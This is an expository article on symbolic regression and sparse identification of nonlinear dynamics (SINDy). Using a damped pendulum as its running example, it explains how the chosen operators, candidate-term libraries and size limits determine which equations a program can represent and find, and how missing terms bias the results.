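# How the chosen operators and candidate terms limit the equations a program can discover

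## How a program searches for an equation

Symbolic regression searches for both a mathematical formula and its coefficients to fit a set of measurements, whereas ordinary regression adjusts only the coefficients of a formula chosen in advance, such as a straight line. Scientists use symbolic regression when they have data but no accepted law, and they value it because it produces an equation they can read and compare with known theory.

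Programs have searched for equations since the 1970s, when Patrick Langley's BACON recovered simple physical laws from idealized data. In 1992 John Koza laid much of the groundwork for genetic programming, a search that keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly selects, recombines and mutates them. It is still central to many symbolic regression methods, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025). *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), a different approach for systems that change over time. SINDy starts from a list of candidate terms and keeps the few that the data support.

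Both methods work with primitives, which are building blocks that a person gives the search in advance. A primitive may be an operator such as +, a function such as sin, or a finished term such as x². In its basic form, neither method adds new primitives during the search, so the person who picks them has already decided much about which equations the search can find.

Makke and Chawla (2023), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, illustrate the task with the force F between two electric charges, q₁ and q₂, at a distance r. A linear model, F = c₀ + c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + c₃r, is easy to read but has the wrong form. A neural network would predict the force well, but nobody could read the law from its weights. An ideal symbolic regression program would return Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r², but to do so it needs multiplication, division and a way to find the constant k.

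### The damped pendulum

A pendulum with friction makes a good running example. Let θ be its angle from the vertical and ω its angular velocity. Its angular acceleration is

−a sin θ − b × ω

where a is the strength of gravity divided by the length of the pendulum, and b measures the friction. Discovery programs usually handle such a law as two equations, each for the rate of change of one variable:

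dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −a sin θ − bω

*AutoSINDy* (Basiri and Nicholson, 2026) uses the pendulum in this form as one of six test systems. The constants vary from study to study. In *SINDy-KANs* (2026), a is 9.81 and b is 0.05, which corresponds to a pendulum one meter long with light friction. The simulated pendulum in *A Data-Driven, Energy-based Approach for Identifying Equations of Motion in Vibrating Structures* (2024) is 0.8 meters long, which makes a about 12.3. The first equation only defines angular velocity. The second is the law the program must find, and one of its two terms contains a sine.

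### Formulas as trees

Genetic programming usually represents a formula as an expression tree, with operators and functions at the branching points (internal nodes) and variables and constants at the leaves.

The tree for −a sin θ − bω has subtraction at its root. The left branch is a multiplication node whose children are the constant −a and a sine node with θ beneath it. The right branch multiplies b and ω. The computer evaluates the formula from the leaves up. It takes the sine of θ, carries out the two multiplications and subtracts the second product from the first.

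This tree has eight nodes: four leaves, three operators with two inputs each, and one sine. Node count is the default measure of complexity in PySR, a widely used open-source program that Cranmer describes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023). The user can change the measure so that, for example, a sine counts as more complex than a plus sign. Aldeia notes that the field has no agreed definition of complexity, and that researchers often use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably but calculate them differently.

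A short list of primitives can generate infinitely many trees. Makke and Chawla give the example of addition, subtraction, multiplication, an identity function and the numbers 1 and −1. With one variable x, these can build every polynomial in x with integer coefficients.

### The genetic programming loop

In *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, a free textbook, Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) set out the standard loop.

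1. **Random trees.** The program draws operators and functions at random, then closes off the branches with variables and constants. A common recipe lets half of the trees grow to a full depth and lets the branches of the other half end early, so that the first population contains many shapes.
2. **Scoring.** The program evaluates every formula on the data and measures the error. The resulting score is the formula's fitness.
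3. **Selection.** In tournament selection, the program picks a few formulas at random and makes the best of them a parent. Mediocre formulas keep some chance of becoming parents, which slows the loss of variety.
4. **Crossover.** The program copies two parents, cuts a randomly chosen branch from one and puts a branch of the other in its place.
5. **Mutation.** The program replaces a random branch with a new random one, or swaps a single node for another of the same kind.

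The new formulas form the next generation, and the program returns to the scoring step. It stops when a formula scores well enough or when it reaches the maximum number of generations.

Poli and colleagues work through one tiny run by hand. The target is x² + x + 1, and the operators are +, −, × and a form of division that returns 1 when the divisor is zero. The score is the sum of the absolute errors at 21 points between −1 and 1, so lower is better. The first population has four random trees, which simplify to x + 1 (score 7.7), x² + 1 (11.0), 2 (17.98) and x (28.7).

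The formula x + 1 passes unchanged into the next generation. Mutation changes the constant 2 to 1, which reduces its error from 17.98 to 11.0. One crossover produces only x again. The other starts from x² + 1, stored as the tree 1 + x × x, and replaces one x with x + 1. The resulting formula, 1 + (x + 1) × x, expands to the target, x² + x + 1, so its error is zero.

The example is contrived, but it shows why recombination can work. One parent contributed the square and the other contributed the linear term. Real runs typically use thousands of formulas and are not guaranteed to find an exact answer.

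Without controls on size, the trees tend to grow from generation to generation with no matching gain in accuracy, a problem known as bloat. The program can set a hard limit on size or depth, or it can penalize size, most simply by adding a fixed amount to the error for each node. PySR uses an adaptive penalty, which worsens a formula's score according to how many formulas of the same size have appeared recently. This keeps both short and long candidates in the search. At the end, PySR returns the most accurate formula it found at each size, and the user weighs accuracy against length.

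Cranmer's PySR also produces nearly all new formulas by mutation. By default, only 1% come from crossover, compared with about 90% in traditional systems. PySR tunes the constants in each formula with a conventional numerical optimizer. Early systems mostly relied on drawing good constants at random, which is a poor way to find a specific value such as 9.81.

None of these refinements changes the set of primitives. Crossover rearranges pieces already in the population, and mutation draws new nodes from the list the user supplied. If sin is not on that list, no tree will contain a sine node, however many generations the program runs.

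### SINDy

SINDy finds an equation by regression rather than by growing formulas. It starts with many candidate terms and assumes that only a few of them matter.

The program puts the measurements in a matrix X, with one row for each moment and one column for each variable. A pendulum measured at 1,000 moments gives 1,000 rows and two columns, θ and ω. A second matrix of the same shape, dX/dt, holds the rates of change. Instruments rarely measure these directly, so the program usually estimates them from differences between neighboring measurements.

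Differentiating measured data amplifies noise, especially rapid noise. For a simple oscillator, Basiri and Nicholson found that 1% noise in the measured variables led to a 45% error in the estimated derivatives. Smoothing helps, and a later variant, weak-form SINDy, avoids differentiating the data by using integrals over short stretches of time.

Next comes the candidate library, the fixed list of terms from which the regression selects. For the pendulum it might contain 1, θ, ω, θ², ω², sin θ and cos θ. The program calculates each term at every moment and stores the results as the columns of the library matrix, Θ(X). The model is then

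dX/dt = Θ(X)Ξ

where Ξ is a table of coefficients with one row per library term and one column per equation. With the seven terms above, Ξ has 14 entries. The correct pendulum model needs three of them: a 1 for ω in the first equation, and −a for sin θ and −b for ω in the second. The other 11 should be zero.

Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared error, would give nearly every term some small coefficient. Brunton and colleagues therefore use sequentially thresholded least squares:

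1. Fit all the coefficients by least squares.
2. Set every coefficient smaller in size than a threshold λ to zero.
3. Fit the remaining terms again.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the set of remaining terms stops changing.

The published code runs ten rounds. One test used a damped oscillator with linear friction and a linear restoring force. The library held all 21 products of x and y up to the fifth degree. In each equation, the method kept two terms and set the other 19 coefficients to exactly zero, giving dx/dt = −0.1015x + 2.0027y and dy/dt = −1.9990x − 0.0994y.

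Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* that a high threshold λ removes real dynamics and a low one leaves spurious terms in the model. For example, the pendulum in *SINDy-KANs* has a friction coefficient of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 would delete the friction term, even though the term is correct and the library contains it. The size of a coefficient also depends on the units of its term, which is one reason Li and colleagues recommend rescaling the columns when their magnitudes differ widely.

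### What the person fixes in advance

In genetic programming, the user chooses the operators and a size limit, and the search can combine the operators freely within that limit. SINDy's regression can only produce a weighted sum of complete terms that the user chose beforehand.

Suppose a law contained sin(1.7θ). Genetic programming with × and sin could build that term and tune the 1.7. SINDy could find it only if sin(1.7θ) were already in its library, because it adjusts only the coefficient in front of each term. Cranmer ranks the expressive power of equation-discovery tools on this basis and puts SINDy's sums of fixed expressions near the bottom.

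SINDy has the advantage of using least squares, which is fast and gives the same answer every time on the same data. Genetic programming relies on random draws, so two runs may end with different formulas.

Either way, a person makes a series of choices before the search starts:

| Choice | Genetic programming | SINDy |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The quantities allowed at the leaves | The columns of X |
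| Primitives | Operators and functions | Finished terms |
| Constants | A range for random draws, or an optimizer | One coefficient per term; numbers inside a term stay fixed |
| Size | A limit on nodes or depth, often with a penalty | The length of the library and the threshold λ |
| Score | An error measure that the user selects | Squared error in the derivatives |
| Effort | Population size and number of generations | Number of refitting rounds |

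The choice of variables can matter as much as the choice of primitives. Li and colleagues describe a pendulum filmed by a camera, and software that tracks the horizontal and vertical position of the weight. The short sine law holds for the angle, so a program given only the two positions would have to discover the conversion to an angle along with the physics. Li and colleagues therefore advise converting the data to the natural coordinates first whenever they are known.

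### Which primitives contain the pendulum equation

A SINDy library can express the pendulum's second equation if it includes both sin θ and ω. The library in *SINDy-KANs* includes both, since it consists of 1, x, x², sin x and cos x, applied to each variable. The method combines SINDy with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a neural network that learns the shape of the functions on its connections. From 1,000 simulated points, the version with two hidden layers found dω/dt = −9.7975 sin θ − 0.0499ω, close to the true values of 9.81 and 0.05. The version with one hidden layer was almost as close but included a small extra term, −0.0185θ, that is not in the true equation.

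Basiri and Nicholson gave standard SINDy a much larger library, with polynomials up to the third degree and the products of those polynomials with sines and cosines. For the pendulum's two variables, this library has 50 terms, counting the constant. It also includes the terms needed for the second equation, which does not use the other 48.

The equation for a pendulum includes the sine of its angle. The 21 polynomial terms that Brunton and colleagues used for their oscillator do not include a sine, and adding polynomials of higher degree would not supply one, because a sine is not a polynomial. SINDy would still return an equation for the pendulum from such a list, but it would be a different equation, without the sine.

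Genetic programming can find a formula only if its operators can build it within the size limit. Basiri and Nicholson ran PySR with +, −, ×, sin, cos, square and cube, and capped each formula at eight nodes. The pendulum's second equation needs exactly eight, so a cap of seven would have excluded it even though sine was among the operators. The four arithmetic operators in Poli and colleagues' worked example could not build that equation at any size, because they can closely approximate a sine over a limited range of angles but no combination of them equals a sine exactly.

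## What a set of operators can express, and at what length

A genetic programming run can miss the pendulum equation because its operators don't include sine, because its size limit is too low, or because it ends before it finds the right tree. The respective remedies are another operator, a higher limit and a better search.

An equation is representable if it can be written exactly with the given primitives, however long the expression. It is reachable if a stated search also finds it within a stated budget, such as a number of generations. The search can't find an equation whose shortest exact form exceeds the size limit. Even within the limit, longer forms are generally harder to find because the number of competing trees grows steeply with length.

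### Weighted sums and compositions

For sparse regression, the representable equations are the linear span of the candidate library. If the library holds the terms f₁ to fₘ, its span contains every function of the form

c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₘfₘ

where the c's are any numbers. The span of 1, θ, ω, sin θ and cos θ contains −9.81 sin θ − 0.05ω. It does not contain sin θ × cos θ, because no weighted sum of the five terms equals that product.

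A library can represent some terms that it does not list. Suppose an instrument measures the pendulum's angle from a line 0.3 radians off the vertical, so that the law contains sin(θ + 0.3). To three decimals, this equals 0.955 sin θ + 0.296 cos θ, so a library that lists sin θ and cos θ can represent it. The regression needs two terms to express what a physicist would write as one.

In *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call methods of this kind "closed-library" and warn that these methods may fail when the true equation contains non-polynomial, rational or nested terms.

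Genetic programming can represent any formula built by applying the operators repeatedly, starting from the variables and constants. This set of formulas is called the closure of the operator set under composition. *A Functional Analysis Approach to Symbolic Regression* (Antonov, Bäck and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the task this way and notes that some functions may not be expressible as a finite composition of the operators.

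Adding sin θ to a candidate library adds one term to the weighted sum, whereas adding sin to an operator set lets a program build sin θ, sin(1.7θ), sin(θ² + ω), sin(sin θ) and infinitely many other formulas.

Combining a variable and any real constants with + and × can produce only polynomials. No polynomial equals sine, even over a short interval, because differentiating a polynomial of degree n n + 1 times gives zero, whereas the derivatives of sine cycle through cosine, −sine, −cosine and back to sine forever.

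A polynomial can still come very close to sine over a limited range of angles. The first three terms of the standard series for sine are θ − θ³/6 + θ⁵/120. At 1 radian (57°), their sum is 0.8417, and the true sine is 0.8415. At 3 radians (172°), the sum is 0.525 instead of 0.141, and after a full turn it is 46.5 instead of 0. This formula would predict moderate swings of a pendulum well but fail badly for one that goes over the top.

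A good fit does not prove that the program has found the law. For any 20 points with different x values, some polynomial of degree 19 or lower passes exactly through all of them. Antonov and colleagues treat two functions as the same if they agree at every measured point, because both then have the same error on those points.

### Closure and sufficiency

Koza asked that a set of primitives have two properties, closure and sufficiency. Closure here means that every tree that crossover or mutation might produce must run without failing, a more practical meaning than closure under composition. Poli and colleagues divide closure into two parts.

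- **Type consistency.** Every operator must accept whatever any other operator returns. An ordinary "if" breaks this rule, because its first input must be true or false and + returns a number. One solution is an "if" with four numerical inputs a, b, c and d, which returns c when a is less than b and d otherwise.
- **Evaluation safety.** No operator may fail on any input. Division by zero and the logarithm of a negative number would both cause trouble, so many programs use "protected" versions that return a default value instead.

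Protection slightly changes what the set can express. With the protected division from the earlier worked example, x ÷ x equals 1 even when x is zero. Since x − x equals 0, the search can build both constants from any variable. Instead of protecting operators, a program can give a very poor score to formulas that fail. But if most formulas fail, most scores are nearly the same, and selection has little basis for favoring one formula over another.

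Sufficiency, another name for representability, means that the primitives can express a solution to the problem. AND, OR and NOT are sufficient for every true-or-false function. The set +, −, ×, ÷, x, 0, 1 and 2 is not sufficient for exp(x), because it can build only ratios of polynomials.

According to Poli and colleagues, a user can guarantee sufficiency only when theory, or experience with other methods, shows that the primitives can be combined into a solution. Logic provides this guarantee for true-or-false functions, and mechanics provides it for the pendulum, because the pull of gravity along the arc is proportional to the sine of the angle. A scientist who has data but no theory lacks this guarantee, even though symbolic regression would be most useful in that situation. Poli and colleagues also say that a few extra primitives usually do not slow the search much but sometimes bias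 it in unexpected ways.

### The same function at greater length

An operator set may lack a function and still represent it. For positive x,

√x = exp(½ × ln x)

because halving a logarithm corresponds to taking a square root. A program with exp, ln and × can therefore represent √x without a square-root operator. The cost is length. The tree for √x has two nodes, and the tree on the right has five. If the program must also build ½ as 1 ÷ (1 + 1), the total rises to nine.

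The two sides differ at zero, where the root is 0 and the logarithm is undefined. If a protected logarithm returns 0 there, the longer formula gives exp(0), which is 1. The way a program protects its operators can therefore make a textbook identity fail at a data point.

Longer forms can also exceed a program's size limit. Basiri and Nicholson's PySR runs allowed eight nodes per formula, exactly enough for the pendulum equation. Without sine, the equation could still have been written using cosine, since sin θ = cos(θ − π/2), but the two extra nodes would have brought it to ten, over the limit. SINDy could not have made this substitution if its library had contained cos θ but no shifted cosine, because it cannot shift the angle inside a term.

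In *All elementary functions from a single operator*, Odrzywołek (2026) investigated how far such substitutions can go. Odrzywołek started with a list of 36 items, including the constants, functions and operations of a scientific calculator, then removed them one at a time and used a computer search to check whether the remaining items could rebuild them.

The resulting formulas are often hard to guess. Using only x + 1, x − 1 and 1/x, for example, one can write the negative of x as

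−x = 1/(1/(1/x + 1) − 1) + 1

This takes seven nodes, counting each of the three operations as one node, whereas a minus sign would take two. The search showed that exp, ln and subtraction were enough to rebuild the whole list. It then showed that a single operator and one constant could do the same.

### One operator for a whole calculator

The operator is

eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y)

and the constant is 1. The name stands for "exp minus log". Odrzywołek compares it to the NAND gate, a component from which engineers can build any digital logic circuit.

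The exponential is the easiest function to recover. Since ln(1) = 0, eml(x, 1) = exp(x). The logarithm takes three applications of the operator:

ln x = eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1))

Working from the inside out:

1. eml(1, x) = e − ln x.
2. eml(e − ln x, 1) = exp(e − ln x) − 0 = eᵉ/x.
3. eml(1, eᵉ/x) = e − ln(eᵉ/x) = e − (e − ln x) = ln x.

For x = 2, the three steps give 2.025, 7.577 and 0.693, and the last is ln 2. The tree has seven nodes, made up of three eml nodes and four leaves (three 1s and one x). A program that has ln as an operator needs two nodes.

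The Endeavour's blog post *Mathematical minimalism* (2026) lists the steps for building arithmetic from these two functions. Subtraction is eml(ln x, exp(y)), because exp(ln x) − ln(exp(y)) = x − y. Negation is 0 − y, addition is x − (−y), and multiplication is exp(ln x + ln y).

Negation by this route requires the logarithm of 0, so it works only if the computer evaluates ln 0 as minus infinity and exp(−∞) as 0. Odrzywołek notes that the C language and the numerical package NumPy do this, while ordinary Python raises an error.

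The trees soon become long. Odrzywołek measured them in two ways, with an exhaustive search for the shortest tree and with a compiler that translates formulas automatically:

| Function | Nodes with its own operator | Shortest eml tree | Compiler's eml tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ln x | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| −x | 2 | 15 | 57 |
| x × y | 3 | 17 | 41 |
| x + y | 3 | 19 | 27 |
| x ÷ 2 | 3 | 27 | 131 |

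The compiler's tree for √x has 139 nodes, which matches the count for exp(½ × ln x). The tree for halving x has 131 nodes, replacing x with the seven-node tree for ln x adds six, and applying the exponential adds two.

Sine raises a further difficulty. In Odrzywołek (2026), in *Diversity of EML-type operators*, a follow-up paper, the explanation rests on a theorem by the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Formulas built from exp, ln and arithmetic within the real numbers eventually stop oscillating as x grows, and sine never does. The eml trees for trigonometric functions avoid the problem by using complex numbers in the intermediate steps, where

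sin x = (e^(ix) − e^(−ix))/(2i)

and i is the square root of −1. Representability therefore depends on the kind of numbers a program uses as well as on its operators. A program that calculates only with real numbers could have exp, ln and all of arithmetic and still be unable to write the pendulum equation.

### How often a search finds the formula

Because every internal node of an eml tree is the same, Odrzywołek could train the trees much like neural networks. Each input to a node is a mixture,

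α + βx + γf

where f is the output of the node below. Setting one of the three weights to 1 and the others to 0 selects the constant 1, the variable x or the result f. Training adjusts all the weights gradually to fit the data, then pushes each one toward 0 or 1. If this succeeds, the result is an exact formula. In one demonstration, a tree with three layers of eml nodes recovered ln x exactly, so the formula also held outside the range of the data.

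A full tree with n layers has 5 × 2ⁿ − 6 weights, which is 14 for two layers and 314 for six. Odrzywołek ran more than 1,000 trials with different random starting weights. The share that recovered the exact formula fell sharply as the trees grew deeper:

| Depth of the tree | Exact recovery from random starting weights |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3–4 | About 25% |
| 5 | Below 1% |
| 6 | None in 448 attempts |

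Odrzywołek also started some runs from the correct weights with random noise added. These runs returned to the correct formula every time, even at depths 5 and 6. The deeper trees could therefore represent their targets, and training could find the correct formula from nearby weights. From random starting weights, training almost never got that close. Even the shortest pure eml tree for multiplying two numbers has a depth of 8, well beyond the depths at which these trials succeeded.

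Gupta and LaGrow (2026), in *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression*, more directly separated what a tree can represent from what a search can find. They trained eml trees of depth 3 in several designs that differed in where the variables could enter. One design let x enter at any node but y only at the bottom, while another let both enter only at the bottom. The first design can represent everything the second can, and more.

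The larger set did not reliably help. On one target, the bottom-only design recovered the formula in 99.6% of runs and the broader design in none. On another, the broader design succeeded in every run and the bottom-only design in 17%. The two designs used different methods for choosing the starting weights, which may explain part of the difference. No design recovered a target with two equally deep branches in any of 3,776 runs.

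Many runs failed late, when the program forced each node to choose a single input. Of 5,376 runs, 77% fitted closely while the weights could still take intermediate values, but only 32% still fitted well after this step.

Gupta and LaGrow also tested a formula for the current through a diode, which simplifies to exp(x) − 1. The bottom-only design failed in all 32 runs, this time because its trees could not represent the formula. An exhaustive check showed that they could not pass x unchanged to the top node, which the formula requires. The broader design recovered the formula in 18 of 32 runs. A success rate of zero can therefore mean either that the design cannot express the formula or that the search missed it.

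Genetic programming with ordinary operators has the same problem. *Galop* (Hill Roy and Kelly, 2026) compared two programs on six standard test formulas, all of which can be written exactly with the operators +, −, ×, ÷, sin, cos, < and >. Each program ran 100 times on each formula, for 100 generations per run. With a population of 10,000, both solved the first formula, x³ + x² + x, in 99% of runs. On the fourth, x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, one succeeded in 28% of runs and the other in 7%. Increasing the population tenfold raised these rates to 44% and 12%.

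Both formulas need only + and ×, so a missing operator does not explain why one is harder to find than the other. The first can be written as x + x × (x + x × x), which has nine nodes. Extending the pattern to the sixth power takes 21 nodes. The tree-based program allowed up to 101 nodes, so its size limit did not rule out either formula.

Results like these are easier to interpret when researchers check beforehand whether the primitives can express each target equation. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) sorts its test problems this way, measuring exact recovery on those its primitives can express and approximation quality on the rest.

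### Functions outside the elementary class

The eml operator can express the functions on Odrzywołek's list and their finite combinations if the program can use complex numbers and trees of any size. Mathematicians call such functions elementary, but some definitions of the term also include the solutions of all polynomial equations, such as x⁵ − x + z = 0 with x as an unknown function of z. Odrzywołek acknowledges that eml cannot express the solutions of general fifth-degree equations and uses the narrower definition, which covers the functions on a scientific calculator.

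Carney (2026) points out in *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* that almost every real number has no eml formula, because there are countably many formulas and uncountably many real numbers. This matters little for measured data, because any finite decimal, such as 9.81, is a fraction and has an eml tree. But even ½ requires 29 nodes in pure eml form, which is a good reason to fit constants numerically instead of building them from 1.

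Several functions that scientists use regularly are not elementary under either definition. The error function, which appears in statistics and in the study of heat flow, is

erf(x) = (2/√π) ∫₀ˣ exp(−t²) dt

Methods that Joseph Liouville developed in the 1830s show that no elementary formula equals this integral. The gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, is not elementary either. Every elementary function satisfies some differential equation built from polynomials, and Otto Hölder proved in 1887 that the gamma function satisfies no such equation.

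A program can approximate these functions even though it cannot represent them exactly. Germany, Abdo and Bakarji (2026), in *EML Trees Are Universal Approximators*, proved that a version of eml with six adjustable numbers per node can come as close as desired to any sufficiently smooth function on a bounded range. For a function of one variable with a bounded second derivative, their construction needs at most 146N − 3 nodes, or 1,457 when N = 10, for an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N². The theorem guarantees that a suitable tree exists, but not that training will find it, and a scientist would learn little about the underlying law from a tree of that size.

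The user can instead add erf to the operator set, which reduces erf(x) to two nodes, but the user must know that the function might matter. The user can also search for a differential equation instead of its solution. If y = erf(x), then y″ = −2xy′, which needs only multiplication once the program has the derivatives. Similarly, even without friction, the formula for a pendulum's angle over time generally involves elliptic functions, which are not elementary, but its equation of motion needs no function beyond sine.

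## What sparse regression returns when a true term is missing

SINDy still returns an equation when its library lacks a true term, such as the sine in the pendulum equation. The regression adjusts the coefficients of the available terms to approximate the missing one, and the fit can look excellent.

The basic method does not check whether a true term is missing from the list of candidate functions. *On the Convergence of the SINDy Algorithm*, a mathematical study of the method, treats the list as fixed and assumes it is large enough. *Ensemble-SINDy*, which adapts the method to scarce and noisy data, acknowledges that nobody can guarantee the list is large enough in practice, because the true system is unknown.

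### How the other terms absorb the missing one

Let y be the column of measured rates of change, Θ the library matrix and ξ the true coefficients of the library terms. Suppose the true law also contains c times a function that the library lacks, and let φ be the column of that function's values. Then

y = Θξ + cφ

Least squares estimates the coefficients as (ΘᵀΘ)⁻¹Θᵀy, where Θᵀ is Θ with its rows and columns exchanged. Substituting the true law for y gives

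ξ + c(ΘᵀΘ)⁻¹Θᵀφ

The second part, the bias, is c times the coefficients that least squares would produce when fitting φ itself. The regression therefore approximates the missing term as closely as it can and adds the coefficients of that approximation to the true ones.

Suppose the true law is y = θ − θ³/6, the library contains only θ, and the angles are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The multiple of θ that best fits θ³ has a coefficient equal to the average of θ⁴ divided by the average of θ², which is (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6. Since the missing θ³ term has a coefficient of −1/6, the bias is −0.1, and the regression returns y = 0.9θ. A million more measurements over the same range would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

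The residual, the difference between the data and the fit, contains only the part of the missing term cφ that lies outside the library's span. The more closely the library's terms approximate cφ, the smaller the residual, so a user who judges the library by its residual is less likely to notice that a term is missing.

At one extreme, φ has no overlap with any library column, so the coefficients stay correct and all of φ appears in the residual. At the other, some weighted sum of the library terms equals φ at every measured point, so the residual is zero. Feedback control can produce this second case. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2016) considers a controller that calculates its input u from the system's current state. The controller's effect then can't be separated from the system's own dynamics using the data alone. If the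 library omits u but can express the controller's rule, the regression will attribute all of u's effect to the library terms. The paper's remedy is to add random noise or an occasional kick to the input.

SINDy applies its threshold to these biased coefficients. The bias can push the coefficient of a small but true term below the threshold, so the program deletes the term, or raise the coefficient of a false term above it, so the program keeps the term.

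### The pendulum without its sine

Suppose the library offers θ and θ³ in place of sin θ, and the angles are again spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian. The least squares fit is

sin θ ≈ 0.998θ − 0.158θ³

Neither term belongs to the true law, so both coefficients consist entirely of bias. For a pendulum one meter long with light friction, and with speeds that vary independently of the angles, the regression would return approximately

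dω/dt = −9.79θ + 1.55θ³ − 0.05ω

The friction coefficient is correct because ω is uncorrelated with the sine on such data. The remaining terms look like a different but plausible law, which a physicist could read as describing a spring that weakens as it stretches.

The largest error in the fit to the sine is about 0.001, at θ = 1. The typical error is 0.0003, or 0.06% of the sine's typical size over that range. Measurement noise of 1% would be about 17 times the typical error, so anyone who looked only at the total error would miss the discrepancy.

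At θ = 3, close to the top of the circle, the cubic gives about −1.26, whereas the sine is 0.14. Because the sign is wrong, gravity in the fitted model pulls the pendulum the wrong way. A real pendulum can balance upside down at 180°, but the fitted model puts this balance point at 144°. A simulated pendulum that swings past 144° speeds up without limit instead of going over the top and coming down the other side.

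### Recovering the start of a Taylor series

Brunton and colleagues ran a similar test in the supplement to the original SINDy paper. They simulated the equation dx/dt = −sin x from ten starting points between −1.25 and 1.25, and gave SINDy three different libraries. With polynomials up to the fifth degree, it returned the first three terms of the Taylor series, the standard expansion of a smooth function in powers of x:

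| Term | Taylor coefficient of −sin x | SINDy's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | −1.0000 |
| x³ | 0.1667 | 0.1664 |
| x⁵ | −0.0083 | −0.0079 |

The regression correctly gave the even powers coefficients of zero. The coefficient of x⁵ is off by about 5%, much more than the other two. The bias formula leads us to expect this because the library lacks the next term in the series, x⁷, and x⁵ is the term most like it.

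The second library held sines and cosines of x and 2x, and the third combined these with the polynomials. SINDy returned only the correct term, −1.0000 sin x, with both libraries, even though the polynomials in the third could approximate the sine.

Brunton and colleagues call the reconstruction from the polynomial library excellent, and it is over the range of their data. But its long-term behavior differs from the true equation's, because the polynomial has only one resting point, at zero, while the true equation has one at every multiple of π. Starting from x = 4, the true solution rises to 2π, but the polynomial's solution falls to 0.

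de Silva, Champion and colleagues (2020), in *PySINDy*, the paper that introduced a widely used software package for the method, cite the Taylor result as a reason to begin with polynomials when nothing is known about the system. They prefer a library based on prior knowledge when there is any. Otherwise they suggest starting with linear terms and adding quadratic and cubic ones until the model performs well enough, partly because large libraries make the regression less stable. *Ensemble-SINDy* gives similar advice and tells users to stop when the models are both sparse and accurate. On gentle swings, the cubic pendulum model already meets both conditions, so a user who followed this advice could stop before ever trying a sine.

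A library's failure can also be obvious. The Lorenz system, a chaotic three-equation model of atmospheric convection, contains only variables and products of two variables, and SINDy recovers it accurately from a polynomial library. Brunton and colleagues then replaced the variables x, y and z with x sin x, y cos y and z sin z. They tried polynomials up to the fifth degree as well as trigonometric functions, but no threshold produced a model that matched the measured rates of change, because the equations in the new variables were far from any sparse sum of the library terms. They write that there is "no simple solution" to the general problem of choosing variables and functions, and they call for combining expert knowledge with automated methods.

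### Deliberately incomplete libraries at Delft

In practice, several terms are often missing, and the equation involves changes in space as well as in time. Weijers (2024) examined this situation with deliberately incomplete libraries in *Threshold Ridge Regression for the Purpose of Turbulence Closure Modelling*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

The motive came from turbulence modeling. Standard industrial simulations average out the rapid fluctuations of a turbulent flow, so they need extra equations to account for the effect of those fluctuations. Sparse regression might find better equations from detailed simulations, but nobody knows every term the library needs.

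Weijers therefore invented a simpler system with a known answer. In it, p stands for the energy of the turbulence and s for the turbulent stress (the thesis writes them as ψ and ϕ), and both drift with the flow. The equation for s has eight terms. Three are production terms, which are multiples of S² and generate s where neighboring parts of the fluid move at different speeds. S is the strain rate, which measures how fast the flow deforms the fluid. The other five terms spread s out, reduce it or link it to p.

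Weijers simulated the system without noise for three steady flows: a vortex, a stream with a bell-shaped speed profile, and a shear layer. Weijers ran the regressions with PDE-FIND, a relative of SINDy for partial differential equations, which relate changes in time to changes in space. Each fit used 1,000 randomly chosen samples. Weijers trained the models with incomplete libraries on the vortex and the stream, then tested the resulting equations by simulating them for the shear layer.

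| Library | What it lacked | What it offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| First | A small term that combines s² with the squared gradient of s | Nothing |
| Second | A larger term, the product of the gradients of s and p | Nothing |
| Third | The same product of gradients | The squared gradient and the second derivative of p, alone and multiplied by powers of s |
| Fourth | All three production terms | S⁴, alone and multiplied by powers of s |

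The substitutes in the third library correlate strongly with the missing term, and Weijers concluded that incomplete libraries generally benefit from such replacements. Even poorly trained models often contained the most important terms with accurate coefficients. The bias formula may explain both findings. A close substitute accounts for most of the missing term's effect, so the coefficients of the correct terms change little. Even without a substitute, a large term that barely overlaps with the missing one keeps roughly its true coefficient.

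The fourth library was the exception. Production is the largest process in the system, and S² contributed up to 57% of the total in the shear layer. S⁴ is large in the same places as S² but grows too steeply to replace it. If a coefficient makes the two equal at a strain rate of 1, S⁴ gives a quarter of the correct production at 0.5 and four times as much as it should at 2. A coefficient that suits one flow will therefore be wrong for another. Weijers concluded that the approach might work for turbulence only if the library contains enough highly correlated candidates and represents production well.

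Weijers scored each model on how well its simulation matched the true one and on its form, with a penalty for every missing or extra term. The model with the best form sometimes gave a worse simulation. A substitute can therefore improve the predictions while moving the equation further from the true law. Weijers also knew which term was missing and could choose substitutes that resembled it, whereas a scientist studying an unknown system would have to guess.

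### Signs of a missing term

According to de Silva and colleagues, an unsuitable library usually produces an inaccurate model with many active terms, often with coefficients of very different sizes. These signs are a useful warning, but a model can lack them even when the library is missing a true term. The cubic pendulum model, for example, has few terms and a tiny error. A change of units can also create large differences in coefficient size. In the cubic fit, the coefficient of θ is about six times that of θ³ in radians, but about 20,000 times as large in degrees.

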